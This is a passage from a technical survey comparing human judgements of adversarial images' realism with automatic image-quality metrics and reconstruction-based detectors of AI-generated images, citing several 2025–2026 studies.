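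Among the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues compare, those that succeeded more often tended to produce images rated less real, although the researchers conclude that success rate and realism do not correlate. The rank correlation between success rate and average rating is −0.83, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if fooling a classifier more often takes larger changes. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between classifiers, had almost the same rating as AdvPP (−0.52) but succeeded on only 3.6% of the photographs.

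DiffAttack fooled people much less often here than in Shaar and colleagues' study, where the eight participants took more than half of its pictures for originals. The target network probably explains much of the difference. Fazlija and colleagues point out that a network trained to resist small perturbations may force attacks to make more obvious changes. Participants in both studies knew they were looking for edits, and people who weren't looking would probably notice fewer.

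The large study did not include a standard pixel-space attack such as PGD, so it cannot show whether latent-space attacks look more natural than pixel-space ones. It does show that using a diffusion model is not enough to make adversarial images pass for real photographs. None of the human studies described here tested an attack that adds only the decoded difference to the photograph.

People may accept an attack more readily when it imitates a change that happens in the real world. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated traffic signs for realism on a five-point scale. Signs attacked with simulated natural damage scored close to real signs. A worn sign can look realistic even though it no longer matches the clean one.

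### Where the automatic measures go wrong

Most researchers rely on computed scores because human studies are slow and expensive. An experiment like Fazlija and colleagues' costs about £215 in participant payments. The next table compares human judgements with computed scores for the same four attacks, both from Shaar and colleagues' study. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for LPIPS and FID.

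| Attack | Judged original | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 23.3 dB | 0.757 | 0.124 | 49.0 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 25.9 dB | 0.718 | 0.323 | 95.8 |
| LTA | 19.0% | 22.3 dB | 0.742 | 0.235 | 96.9 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 26.9 dB | 0.765 | 0.232 | 121.1 |

P2FA has the best PSNR and SSIM, but people recognised its pictures as modified more often than those of any other attack. DiffAttack has a worse PSNR than both pixel-space attacks, yet its pictures were by far the hardest to recognise as modified. PSNR, like the ℓ2 norm, doesn't measure whether people can see a change.

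SSIM and LPIPS still compare each part of an image with the same part of the original, so the green sofa would worsen their scores however convincing it looked. They are reasonable measures of how well two images match, but poor tests of whether an image looks unedited.

Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 image-quality measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, with the average human rating of each adversarial image. TOPIQ, a neural network that scores an image against its original, matched the ratings most consistently, but the match was still weak for most attacks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA and 0.10 for AdvPP.

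Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the measures, unlike the raters, used the original images. The ratings were also noisy. DiffAttack's and ACA's images had only about two ratings each on average, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect measure. Noise is a less convincing explanation for AdvPP, whose images had about ten ratings each.

FID does not compare individual pairs of images, so it does not directly penalise a harmless edit. It matched the human order in Shaar and colleagues' study, although the order of GI-FGSM and LTA depends on a tiny difference. In Fazlija and colleagues' study, the Fréchet distance, which is the calculation behind FID, was applied to features from the DINOv2 network and gave exactly the opposite order to people's average ratings.

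| Attack | Images in the set (approx.) | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,730 | 147 | 0.067 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 910 | 548 | 0.074 | −1.67 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | −1.16 |
| SemAdv | 420 | 1,329 | 0.041 | −1.06 |
| AdvPP | 240 | 1,865 | 0.049 | −0.52 |

NCF had the lowest, and therefore best, Fréchet distance, although people found its images the least convincing. Fazlija and colleagues treat this as a warning about such measures, but differences in set size probably explain much of the mismatch. The comparison used only images from successful attacks, so NCF had more than ten times as many as AdvPP. Like FID, the Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets. A small set also covers fewer of the subjects in the 2,966 real photographs, which increases the distance however real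 each picture looks.

The kernel distance also compares two sets of features, but its usual estimate does not have the same bias towards large sets. Its ranking matches people's in putting SemAdv and AdvPP first, but differs in putting both NCF and cAdv ahead of the two remaining diffusion attacks. Researchers could therefore reach nearly opposite conclusions about which attack is most natural, depending on which of the two set-based measures they use.

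Some measures compare a picture with its original, while others score the picture alone. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses both kinds, and its results for ACA and AdvFlow reverse from one kind to the other.

| Measure | AdvFlow | ACA | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original (DINOv2 features) | 0.98 | 0.51–0.53 | higher |
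| FID | 22–23 | 65–67 | lower |
| NIMA-AVA, no original | 4.74 | 5.38 | higher |
| MUSIQ-KoniQ, no original | 47.9 | 55.5 | higher |

AdvFlow's images match their originals far better than ACA's do, but ACA scores best on all five measures that need no original, including the two in the table. Those measures assess the general quality of images, not whether they look unedited. Fazlija and colleagues' participants recognised most of ACA's images as modified despite its good scores, although the two studies attacked different classifiers and so used different pictures.

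Song, Go and Jung's own attack uses a text-guided image editor to change the background, the weather or an object's material. A successful edit should keep the label and look plausible, but it has to differ from the original somewhere, so the attack's similarity score of about 0.8 is weak evidence of whether the edits look natural. They used an AI model to reject implausible edits and reported no human ratings.

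An AI model may not be a reliable substitute for human raters. Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate images on the same scale people used. It gave negative ratings to 89% of DiffAttack's images, 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP was positive (0.50), while people's was negative. Newer models may do better, but their ratings would also need to be compared with people's.

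### Traces of the autoencoder

An image that looks natural to everyone can still be statistically unusual. Suppose an attacker submits a decoded image. It has no range error, so passing it through the same autoencoder again adds only inversion error. An ordinary photograph usually has range error as well. The distance

d(x, G(E(x)))

therefore tends to be smaller for images that the autoencoder has already decoded than for photographs.

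*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) describes three detectors that use this difference to recognise AI-generated pictures. The simplest, AEROBLADE, measures the distance with LPIPS and labels an image as generated if the distance is small. It works best with the autoencoder that produced the image, so a detector may need to try several autoencoders.

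A photograph with little fine detail, such as one of a clear sky, can also have a small reconstruction error. A second detector, HFI, allows for this by subtracting the error of a blurred version of the same image. A third, RDD, also compares the image with a rotated copy. Rotation should hardly affect a photograph's error, but it makes a generated image harder for the autoencoder to reproduce.

Researchers built these detectors for pictures that a model generates from scratch, but the same reasoning applies to adversarial images that come straight from a decoder, such as those of DiffAttack and LTA. The decoder leaves traces whether or not the picture looks natural or keeps its label. Adding only the decoded difference to a photograph should weaken the trace, because the result keeps detail that the decoder cannot reproduce. Demchenko and colleagues found that small adversarial perturbations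 made the detectors fail, as did Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) in *Fragile Reconstruction*.
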